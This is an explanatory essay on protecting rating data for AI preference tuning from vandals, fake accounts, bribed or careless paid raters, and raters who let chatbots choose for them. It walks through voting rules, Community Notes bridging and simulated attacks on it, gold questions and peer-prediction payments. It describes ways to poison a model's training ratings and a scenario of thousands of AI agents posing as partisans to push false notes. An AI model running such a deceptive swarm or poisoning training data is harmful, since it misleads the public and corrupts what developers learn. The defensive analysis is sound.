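Both rules fail on an item that no honest person has rated, because one vandal then decides its score. Such items are common when there are far more things to rate than people willing to rate them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore look for rules under which no voter can move any score by more than a fixed amount L. One of these rules chooses the score z that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

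z² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each rating.

The first term pulls the score towards zero. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same strength, however extreme the rating is. As a result, one vandal can move the score by at most L, and ten vandals by at most 10L.

With L = 0.01, a lone vandal who punishes an unrated reply gives it a score of −0.01, compared with −1 under the median. In the worked example, 60 approvals give a score of +0.59 with one punishment and −0.40 with 100 fake punishments. The rule therefore works well against a single vandal, but the system still needs another way to prevent fake accounts.

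The limit on each voter's influence, L, also makes it hard to reward good answers on obscure subjects. If only three people ask about a rare disease and all three approve the answer, its score is only +0.03, even if the answer is excellent. A larger L would give their approval more weight, but it would increase every vandal's influence equally. Allouah and colleagues' full system also adjusts for harsh and generous raters. They prove that, given enough overlapping ratings, it recovers preferences on which everyone agrees. They conjecture that no rule with a fixed limit per voter could do the same for preferences that only a majority shares.

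### Inviting raters at random

Most of a vandal's power on an obscure subject comes from choosing what to rate. Suppose a vandal controls 200 of a system's million accounts. If users can rate any reply they like, the vandal can use all 200 accounts on a subject where only 50 honest users have pressed the button. But if the system picks 100 accounts at random to rate a reply, the chance that any of them belongs to the vandal is about 2%.

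A system that invites raters at random still has to check for fake accounts. If someone added 100,000 fake accounts to a million real ones, the fakes would make up about 9% of each sample. Their share of the responses would be higher, since vandals would presumably accept every invitation while many honest people ignore theirs.

If the system includes new accounts, newcomers are as likely to be invited as anyone else, but they can't volunteer for the subjects they know best. Small groups are at a greater disadvantage. A group that makes up 1% of users will have no members in 37% of samples of 100 people, so a random panel could easily approve the answer about the religious custom without hearing from anyone who follows the religion. The developer could invite more people from that group, but would have to know who belongs to it.

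Community Notes selects new contributors partly at random. A witness from X told Canada's Parliament that the company admits applicants every week in "a fair and randomized process", according to openparliament.ca. Once admitted, contributors can choose what to rate. According to Baxter, the system also compares ratings from random samples of raters with ratings from people who chose to rate a note, and treats a large difference as a warning of manipulation. A large difference could also mean that the people who chose the note know more about its subject.

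### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. The note must appeal to people who have usually disagreed in the past, a requirement known as bridging. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the basic formula. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the system predicts it as

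μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The system finds the other values that best fit all the ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.17, as Truong and colleagues found for the real data, and consider raters of average leniency with viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8. A partisan note has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.9. The formula predicts ratings of 0.99 from one side and −0.45 from the other, which correspond to "helpful" and "not helpful". For a neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0.1, it predicts 0.85 and 0.69. If a thousand more supporters approve the partisan note, the system will mostly attribute their approval to the viewpoint they share with the note, so the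 note stays unpublished.

A vandal who wants to block a good note has an easier task, because making one side appear to dislike it may be enough. Truong and colleagues tested this by running the published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published none of those notes. A filter is supposed to remove anyone whose ratings match the system's decisions less than two thirds of the time. But at about 12%, the bad raters had influenced those decisions so much that the filter no longer identified them.

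A group that marked down only notes with one viewpoint had to be about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful notes on that side. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or preferred certain viewpoints, as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These percentages don't translate directly to the real system, where 12% of 1.3 million raters would be about 156,000 people. But the simulated vandals rated notes at random, while real ones can concentrate on a few, and a real note gets only about 84 ratings on average. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes one such attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts, though some of them may have sincerely disliked the note.

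In the TED conversation, Audrey Tang described a more sophisticated attack in which one person runs 5,000 AI agents. Some appear left-wing and some right-wing, and all behave normally until they agree on a false note. Baxter answered that the system has defences besides bridging, including the phone check, scores for raters' past reliability, and a rule that may treat people with very similar ratings as one person. False notes also tend to attract attention and new ratings, which can remove them. He gave no figures for how well these defences would stop such an attack.

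Bridging also hurts honest users by blocking many helpful notes. Even with no bad raters, the system in Truong and colleagues' simulations left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished under mild conditions, and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. It missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where everyone rated every note, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss. On the real site, only about 10% of notes reach "helpful" status, and the share is falling, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Many of the rest may not deserve that status, but ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished, and that helpful notes appeared a median of more than 15 hours after the misleading post.

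Minorities can also lose out because the formula places everyone on a single line, which in practice mostly separates political left from right. The thousand religious users might be spread evenly along it. The system would then register scattered objections on both sides instead of identifying a group whose agreement it should require. If these users rated many things alike, the rule against look-alike accounts might also count several of them as one person.

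### A guarantee that holds against a malicious majority

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proves that honest users can do well even when they don't know who else is honest. In his model, the system repeatedly offers a pair of users the chance to interact, and each then learns how much they gained or lost. One member of the pair can also be a passive resource, such as a film. This case is closer to that of a person deciding whether to read a chatbot's reply.

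The guarantee compares the honest users' total gain with OPT, the amount they would have gained by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else. For N users and T interactions, with gains and losses of at most ρ each,

expected total gain ≥ OPT − C × ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3),

where C is a constant. If each user takes part in more interactions, OPT can grow faster than the loss. Eight times as many interactions per user halve the loss per interaction.

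The method starts by allowing every pair of users to interact. After each reported gain or loss, a learning algorithm makes future interactions less likely between groups that do badly together and more likely within groups that do well. Christiano (2016) states in the conference version that the method works even with "a supermajority of malicious users".

The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. A minority therefore doesn't have to accept the majority's judgement, but its members can lose more while the system learns. If a group makes up a share α of all users, the limit on the average loss per member is proportional to 1/α, so it is ten times as high for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%.

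Christiano assumes that honest users follow the protocol and can verify one another's identities, communicate with everyone, and share a source of random numbers. Interactions must happen one at a time. They must also be equally valuable to both sides on average, unless users can pay each other or one side is a passive resource. He calls the protocol "far from practical" and estimates that in one plausible setting each user would need tens of thousands of interactions. Better mathematics might reduce that to hundreds.

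The guarantee limits the damage from each dishonest user, but Christiano writes that the limit isn't tight enough to discourage someone from creating many fake accounts. One remedy he considers is to require a deposit large enough to cover any harm a new user might do, and return it after a good interaction. Honest newcomers would then also have to pay the deposit before anyone trusted them.

Christiano's method is also difficult to apply to a chatbot. It helps each group choose what to interact with, as Cobot's separate policies served different people, but it doesn't combine everyone's ratings into one reward for training a shared model.

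### Using these defences in preference tuning

A developer could apply some of these limits directly to preference tuning. For instance, the developer could weight each record by one divided by the number of records from the same user, so that 100 presses from one person would together count as much as a single press from another. The 100 fake accounts would still get around this. The 2026 method for making DPO resist reversed comparisons limits the damage from a fixed number of reversals, so it also needs some other check to keep that number small.

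None of the studies in this section tuned a language model on presses from real vandals. The closest proposal comes from Community Notes, which has let AI programs write notes since 2025, while human raters decide which to publish. In the TED conversation, Baxter described "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would in effect use the bridging rule as the reward. It would train a model to write notes that are found helpful by all of a group of simulated raters who usually disagree.

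One angry faction would find it hard to push such a model towards its own side. But the simulated raters would have to learn from real ratings, so a group that regularly marked down accurate notes on some subject could make the simulation predict that one side dislikes them. Training would then steer the model away from writing such notes. Rewarding agreement between opponents makes sense for public notes on disputed claims, but a chatbot trained this way might learn to avoid good answers that only a small group finds useful, even when someone in that group is asking.

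## What changes when raters are paid?

Most of the defences described so far work with whatever ratings people choose to give. A developer who pays for ratings can also decide who gives them, what they rate, and what happens to someone who rates badly. But some people will press the button only for the money, regardless of how the AI replied.

### What pay can buy

Few people rate without pay, and satisfied users tend to stop rating, which gives persistent malicious raters more influence. Payment could keep honest users rating.

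Pay also lets a developer assign the work, so hired raters have to judge whatever they are given, while volunteers can choose what to rate. The developer can set a qualification test, ask for proof of identity, and write the rules into a contract.

A paid rater also risks losing future income. Suppose a rater expects to earn another $2,000 from an account, and there is a 5% chance that the company will notice a few deliberately false ratings and close it. The expected loss is $100, so a joke or a $50 bribe isn't worth the risk. A volunteer who loses a free account can open another.

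There is some evidence that paid workers worry about the quality of their work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs that pay small fees. The workers looked for signs of planets in graphs of stars' brightness and could stop whenever they liked. Many stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. An employer who rejects a job withholds the fee and lowers the worker's approval rate, which other employers use to decide whom to hire. Some workers also wanted to do the job well.

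When the work is a matter of opinion, paid raters who worry about rejection may pick the reply that the employer seems to want. Honest disagreement could therefore be harder to detect among paid raters than among unpaid ones.

### A game in which pay improved the ratings

*Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) tested paying raters in an online game. Players collected coins on virtual islands and received the coins' value in real money. To reach the next island, a player chose between two ferries, drawn from nine types that differed in speed. A faster ferry left more time for collecting coins. Players could rate the ferries, and a shared scoreboard showed the average ratings. During half of the game, each rating earned a small bonus, whether or not it was accurate.

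Players rated 35% of their rides when they couldn't earn a bonus and 70% when they could. UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most* describes these figures as shares of players, but the researchers counted rides. About 46% of the players rated more often when they could earn the bonus.

Those players also rated more accurately. The researchers measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a player's ratings explained by the ferries' true speeds. The average was 0.44 for players who responded to the bonus and 0.20 for those who didn't. Accuracy was also higher among free riders, who used the scoreboard but sometimes declined to add to it. According to UC Davis, players who had rated without a reward tended to rate the ferries much too highly, and the free riders' lower scores balanced this out.

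The bonus worked by changing whose ratings reached the scoreboard, and didn't measurably improve any group's accuracy. In a simulation based on the real ratings, the scoreboard took about 80 turns with the bonus to solve half of the problem of choosing the faster ferry, and more than 500 without it. In a simpler version of the game, with levers instead of ferries, the share of turns rated rose only from 37% to 51% with the bonus, but the players who responded to it were again the more accurate.

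In the groups that had the bonus first, the players who had responded to it gave 803 ratings with the bonus and 276 after it stopped. Their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had defined these players as the ones who rated more when paid, so the drop doesn't show that pay had destroyed their goodwill.

The game differs from a reward button. All the players were Mechanical Turk workers who earned $9 an hour for taking part, so "unpaid" means only that they earned nothing extra for their ratings. Nobody outside the game had a reason to promote a slow ferry.

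The researchers also removed automated players, which a real company can't be sure of doing. Before the game, everyone estimated how many matches were in a series of pictures. The web page's code contained the correct answers, which a program could read but an ordinary person wouldn't see. This trap flagged 11.3% of standard workers as bots, compared with 1.6% of workers who had more than 5,000 completed jobs and an approval rate above 99%. Tchernichovski and colleagues threw away the bots' data but paid the bots in full so their owners wouldn't learn about the trap and adapt.

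The highly approved workers also rated more accurately, with an average R² of 0.60 compared with 0.34 for the standard group. That gap is about as large as the one between players who responded to the bonus and those who didn't, so a company may gain as much from choosing its raters carefully as from paying them.

### Pay by the item rewards speed

If a company pays for each rating, a rater can earn more by spending less time on each one. Mao and colleagues measured this effect by paying 356 workers in three ways to search graphs of stars' brightness for the dips a planet causes when it passes in front of a star. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew the right answers. They set the rates so that the three groups would earn similar hourly wages, which came to between $4.80 and $5.58.

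| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (volunteers) | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| 2 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.3 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the mark drew about 40% more marks than those paid by the minute, but a smaller share of their marks were correct. Mao and colleagues had predicted that workers paid by the mark might "see" more dips without meaning to cheat. A company that paid raters for each fault they reported in a chatbot's replies could expect the same bias.

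The volunteers came from an astronomy project, Planet Hunters. They were about as accurate as the paid workers overall and did relatively well on the hardest graphs. The comparison is rough because the volunteers' version of the task included extra questions, which may also explain why they were slower. None of the paid groups earned more for being right. A few rules, such as spending at least five seconds on each graph and making no more than eight marks, prevented the worst abuse.

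Paying raters more may not make them more accurate. In an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009), workers put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette that people who earned more agreed to do more work but were not measurably more accurate, so careless workers handed in more mediocre work. Mason and Watts suggest that people judge what a job is worth by the rate offered, so those on a higher rate don't feel better paid. They also found that workers put in more effort when they were paid only for a completed batch than when they were paid for each item.

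More ratings of the same quality still help a developer, because they reduce a malicious rater's share of the total. Better ratings may require a bonus for quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that such bonuses improved the work on some tasks. But the developer must be able to recognise good work, which is hard when raters are judging tact or style and there is no answer key. Several payment formulas are designed to get around this problem.

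### Small payments and goodwill

A very small payment can be worse than none. In *Pay Enough* (1998; journal version 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students in Israel a 50-question quiz. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. One group of 40 earned nothing more, while the other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average score | Students with fewer than 16 correct answers |
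|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The evidence for a difference between no payment and 0.1 shekel is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. Much of the difference came from students who seem to have stopped trying. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 and 30.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

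They found a similar pattern among 90 pairs of teenagers collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised a sum equal to 1% of their collection brought in 154, and those promised 10% brought in 219. Again, the evidence for the drop at 1% was fairly weak, and chance could explain the difference between 239 and 219.

People who set the pay may not expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would receive 1 shekel for each correct answer a quiz-taker gave, and asked whether they wanted to give the quiz-taker 0.1 shekel of it. Of these students, 46 chose to pay. Based on the average scores, they could expect to keep about 21 shekels, compared with 28 if they had offered nothing.

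A chatbot company that paid raters a token sum for each press could make the same mistake. If the students who gave up are like raters who press at random, the share of careless raters would rise from 15% to 27.5%. By the earlier formula, the system would learn at 73% of full speed instead of 85%.

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that pay also does harm gradually. It describes a cycle on data-collection platforms in which payment replaces people's interest in the work, so the platforms raise rewards and tighten control, and people respond by looking for shortcuts. Splitting the work into tiny repetitive tasks makes this worse, because workers no longer see its purpose. Santy and colleagues prefer settings that people enjoy for their own sake, such as games that produce useful data as a by-product.

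Their essay relies on older psychology experiments. In one, preschool children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after receiving a promised reward, while those who got a surprise reward did not lose interest. Gneezy and Rustichini, reviewing this literature, report that pay reduced people's interest when it depended on performance, but not when it was a fixed sum. An hourly wage may therefore damage goodwill less than a payment for each press, and Mao and colleagues' results also favour paying for time.

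The ferry game seems to contradict Santy and colleagues, since its unpaid enthusiasts were the worse raters. But pay could attract better raters in the short term and still weaken their interest over several years, and the game was too short to test that. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that relying on goodwill also has risks. Users of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions for free, altered or deleted their own posts to hinder AI training because they resented others profiting from their work. Volunteers who rate for a company that profits from their ratings could sabotage them for the same reason.

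### Midjourney's free hours

Midjourney, which generates pictures from written descriptions, used to give free computing time to users who ranked images. The rankings helped it improve its algorithms and choose pictures for its front page. The company ended the scheme in an undated notice, *Halting free-gpu rewards*, because of "extensive automation / abuse". A large group, "perhaps as much as 50%", seemed to be ranking images only to get free hours, and this was starting to hurt the company's systems.

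The 50% figure is clearly a rough guess, and the notice doesn't specify whether it refers to people, rankings or hours. If half of all rankings were random and the rest honest, the system would have learned half as fast, but not in the wrong direction.

Midjourney then went back to volunteers, relying on "altruism and fun to see what happens". It also promised raters a personalised version of its model that would learn from their ratings. Random rankings had been enough to earn free hours, but they would make a rater's personalised model produce worse pictures. Cobot's separate policies gave its users a similar reason to press sincerely. Personalisation protects only the personalised part of the model, though, because false rankings could still enter the data that trains the shared version.

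### Spam in an expert programme

Professional data companies have had trouble with paid contributors too. Scale AI recruits large numbers of contractors to write and judge training material for AI developers. Its "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to provide Google with specialists in various subjects. According to Techmeme's *Internal docs*, Sam Blum reported in Inc. that internal documents described a flood of "spammy behavior" from unqualified contractors.

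Landymore gives more detail from Inc.'s report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and ChatGPT-written reasoning. Many still got paid because there were too few staff to catch them. Some who lost their accounts returned by hiding their location. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but a former manager recalled that nobody checked. The same manager said another team at Scale AI once sent 800 spammers into a single group.

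Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company told staff to reject or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers there too. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

A spokesperson for Scale AI said that Inc.'s story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents are therefore good evidence that paid spammers got in, but not that they damaged Google's models. They also show that the advantages of hiring, such as contracts and degree requirements, don't deter spammers unless the company checks who is doing the work.

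### Accounts for sale

Identity checks are only a partial safeguard, because people can sell or rent out their accounts after passing them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts at Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and at similar firms. Outlier bases pay on the usual wages in each country, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through an account registered in Spain or Canada.

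Two reporters posed as traders to investigate. In their first test, they pretended to be a man living in Spain. A contact with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the man's name and started the process using a Spanish internet connection and the reporters' Spanish phone number. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. The contact claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work a day.

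They also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. They paid $70, then $30 for software to avoid fraud checks, but the seller demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. In another test, they advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Several experienced workers in Kenya replied, and one said that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep 50%.

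The people using borrowed accounts mostly wanted wages, which gave them a reason to rate well. One Kenyan worker explained that poor work gets accounts suspended. A skilled person using a borrowed account may give better ratings than its owner would. But Outlier would no longer know who was rating, and a vandal could get an account through the same market.

The market also weakens the threat of dismissal. If a rater can replace a closed account for $100, losing it costs about $100 instead of $2,000. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss falls from $100 to $5, and a $50 bribe becomes worth taking. The $100 is only illustrative, since AlgorithmWatch paid that much and received nothing, and fraud among sellers makes replacing an account riskier than this calculation assumes.

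Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it looks for suspicious behaviour in real time. It does catch some people. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why. An American student who worked for the company had noticed many more bans.

### Raters who let an AI do the work

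A paid rater can copy two replies into a chatbot, ask which is better, and submit its choice. The developer would then unknowingly pay human wages for a chatbot's judgment. Most studies of this behaviour concern written answers, because text leaves more evidence than a click.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is an early study of AI use among Mechanical Turk workers, who were asked to summarise text. The researchers trained a program to tell human summaries from AI ones, ran it on the workers' summaries, and compared the results with records of the workers' keystrokes. They concluded that AI use was already widespread.

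Later figures vary widely. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), researchers report that up to 45% of submissions in their own laboratory's studies clearly involved AI. One participant's answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to.

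How often people use AI to answer seems to depend heavily on the platform. In a series of surveys with 250 participants, the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced the share but didn't necessarily improve the data. None of the participants had an AI agent operating the browser, so these figures don't cover raters who hand the whole job to AI.

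Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a much lower estimate. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that a chatbot had probably written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. It sells access to survey participants, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the 16% result suggests that the tool could find AI text where it was common.

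Quality checks may favour people who cheat. About 9% of 928 participants in studies on Prolific between May and July 2025 appear to have pasted in text from an AI or another source, according to keystroke records. They scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to lift an average performer above about 93% of the rest. A company that used gold questions (test items with known answers) might therefore keep the raters who used AI and dismiss some who did their own work.

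If many paid raters let the same AI choose for them, they will make the same mistakes, though the AI's choices may still be better than a careless person's. If five people each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, though the unanimous vote will look far more convincing. Copied votes would also hide sincere disagreements between groups.

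### Yupp

Yupp, which launched in June 2025, tried paying raters on a public site that anyone could join. A user typed a prompt, compared replies from two AI models, chose the better one and gave reasons. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a digital scratch card then revealed a reward, usually up to 250 credits, with 1,000 credits worth a dollar. Prompts cost credits, and a user could withdraw no more than $10 a day or $50 a month. The reviewer made $6 in about half an hour, but put typical earnings at $1 to $5 an hour.

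SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Yupp promised at launch to give more credits for better feedback. A Tom's Guide reviewer noticed that she earned more when she selected more feedback options. If the system treated extra selections as a sign of quality, users could have raised their pay by ticking boxes without thinking. The monthly limit made it unprofitable to cheat with a single account, but someone with 20 accounts could have aimed for $1,000 a month. Whether anyone did so on a large scale is unknown.

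Yupp used the comparisons to rank models and sold anonymised feedback to AI developers. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and collected millions of preferences each month, according to Failory. But on 31 March 2026, its founders, Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne, announced that it would close. It had raised $33 million and had been open to the public for less than a year, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by techx24 as *Yupp shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon* (2026).

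The founders explained that Yupp "didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", meaning that too few customers wanted it. They attributed this partly to the rapid improvement of AI models, according to Briefly's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*. Failory reports that they also cited a shift from chatbots to agents that use tools and carry out tasks, which are harder to judge by comparing two replies. Fraud was not among these reasons, so the closure is not evidence that false ratings ruined the site or that paying the public for ratings can't work.

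### Whom pay deters and whom it attracts

Paying raters is most likely to deter vandals who want amusement. Paid raters have to prove their identity and judge hundreds of assigned replies, which is dull work, and a vandal who is caught would lose a source of income. Pay attracts people who want the money for as little effort as possible. They have no interest in making the AI worse, and usually produce random or copied ratings.

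Suppose 5% of volunteers' presses are vandalism and the rest are honest. Switching to paid raters cuts vandalism to 1%, but 20% of the presses are now careless. Under the formula for a mixed crowd, 1 − c − 2q, where c is the careless share and q is the vandals' share, the system's learning speed falls from 90% to 78% of what it would be with only honest raters. On a popular subject, the developer would be paying raters and getting slightly worse training.

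On an obscure subject, paying raters can change which answer the system learns. In the earlier example, 200 false presses outweighed 50 honest ones, and the system learned the false answer at 60% of full speed. If the developer assigns paid raters to that subject at random, vandals still make up about 1% of them, and the system learns the true answer at 78% of full speed. The developer can make up for the slower learning by buying more ratings, as long as the careless raters don't all copy the same AI.

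Pay does much less to deter someone who expects to make more money by skewing the results, such as a company promoting its own model. Such a rater could take the job, rate honestly for weeks, and lie only when a relevant item came up. The wages would also help fund the attack, since a $100 fake account earning $35 an hour would pay for itself in about three hours.

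## Can payments make honest rating the best strategy?

A company can decide who has earned a bonus for honest rating by checking each rater's answers against answers it already knows or against other raters' answers. Researchers have also looked for ways to combine ratings so that a rater gains nothing by lying, even without a bonus.

### Gold questions

The company mixes a few gold questions, whose answers it knows, into the ordinary work and pays the bonus to people who get them right. Someone who picks at random between two replies will get one gold question right half the time, but ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of ratings a worker gives, so a worker who gives 400 ratings would get 20.

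Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question must have an answer that is certain and must look like the other items. They tested the second requirement on 90 people from Prolific. Participants chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the other pairs for 45 people, while for the other 45 the prompt in those questions announced an attention check and named the reply to select.

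| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, for people who got both gold questions right | For people who got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions were somewhat better at separating careful raters from careless ones. But everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. A person clicking at random also had a one in four chance of getting it.

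Many questions about a chatbot's replies have no certain answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of choosing between two competent replies to "What is the history of the bed?" A company can leave such questions out of the test, but then it learns nothing about how honestly people rate them. It can instead use its staff's opinion as the answer. When OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it marked down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Like the filters described earlier, such a test can exclude people who honestly disagree.

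Raters can also learn to recognise gold questions. Suppose 200 raters each answer 20 gold questions from a pool of 100. Each gold question then reaches 40 people on average, while an ordinary pair may reach only three or four. Raters who compare notes can spot the repeated questions, answer those carefully and rush through the rest. A larger pool would help, but *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that gold questions are difficult and costly to make.

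Liu and colleagues reduce the cost by using a reward model to select the pairs on which it is most confident, with human experts checking the selection if necessary. On most of six public datasets, the model's preference matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. But if the model was trained on false ratings and no expert checked the selected pairs, the company might pay raters to repeat a vandal's answer.

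A pass mark also encourages people to do just enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single bonus for passing with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. It calculates how much the company loses because it can't observe quality directly. With n checked ratings, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the single bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss by about 56% under the single bonus and 75% under rising pay.

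*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes judging raters by how consistent their own ratings are, which requires no answer key. This can expose someone who clicks at random, but not a vandal who punishes every reply about one company, because those ratings are consistent. The proposal assumes that bad raters are tired or careless, not malicious.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even sincere people may be inconsistent, because they often answer without holding any opinion. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Bonuses can't get raters to honestly report opinions they don't have.

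For volunteers, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a hidden test. The site shows replies from two models, one known to be weaker, and gives less weight to ratings from users who often prefer the weaker model. Like any gold question, this test misses a vandal who rates honestly except on one chosen subject.

### Paying raters who agree

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how their report compares with another rater's report on the same item. The simplest version pays 10 cents for a match. Suppose a rater who has seen a good answer expects the peer to say "good" with probability 0.8, and a rater who has seen a bad answer expects this with probability 0.4. If the peer is honest, the rater can expect to earn the following amounts.

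| What the rater saw | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 8 cents | 2 cents |
| A bad answer | 6 cents | 4 cents |

Honesty pays better in both cases. The probabilities imply that raters judge two thirds of answers to be good, so an honest rater earns 7.3 cents on average. But if all raters always say "good", each earns 10 cents without reading anything. If the others do this, a rater who honestly reports a bad answer earns nothing.

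Paying raters when their ratings match can also fail when everyone else is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which most people like a product. Because of this, a customer who has had a bad experience still believes the next customer will report a good one with probability 0.54, so they would earn more by saying "good" than by telling the truth.

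Miller and colleagues solve this by using each report to predict the peer's report. The rater's score is

ln(the probability that the prediction gave to what the peer actually reported).

In their example, a report of "good" leads the system to predict "good" from the peer with probability 0.71. A report of "bad" leads it to predict "good" with probability 0.54, which is what the disappointed customer really believes. Honesty then gives an expected score of

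0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69,

while saying "good" gives

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

The company can add a constant to every payment so that none is negative. The customer only has to report the experience, since the system calculates the payments.

The system has to estimate these probabilities from past ratings, and raters have to trust its estimates. A rater with private information about the next rater may still gain by lying. Honesty is also the best choice only if the other raters are honest. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the peer at random after all the ratings are in, which makes it harder to collude. They also show how to take each rater's bonus from another rater's, which keeps the total fixed, so the group cannot profit from always saying "good". The average bonus is then zero, so the company has to pay for the work in some other way.

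### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the profit from always saying "good" without fixing the total. Their rule subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach even if they ignored the items:

bonus = 10 cents × (agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items).

Agreement is 1 if two reports match and 0 if they don't. The simplest version of the second term compares the rater's report on one other item with the peer's report on a different one.

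If everyone always says "good", both terms are 1 and the bonus is zero. Tossing a coin also earns nothing on average. In the worked example, two honest raters agree on the same item with probability

(2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 0.733,

and on unrelated items with probability

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.556.

Honest rating therefore earns about 1.8 cents. This is much less than the 7.3 cents under the first rule, but a rater can no longer earn more by skipping the reading.

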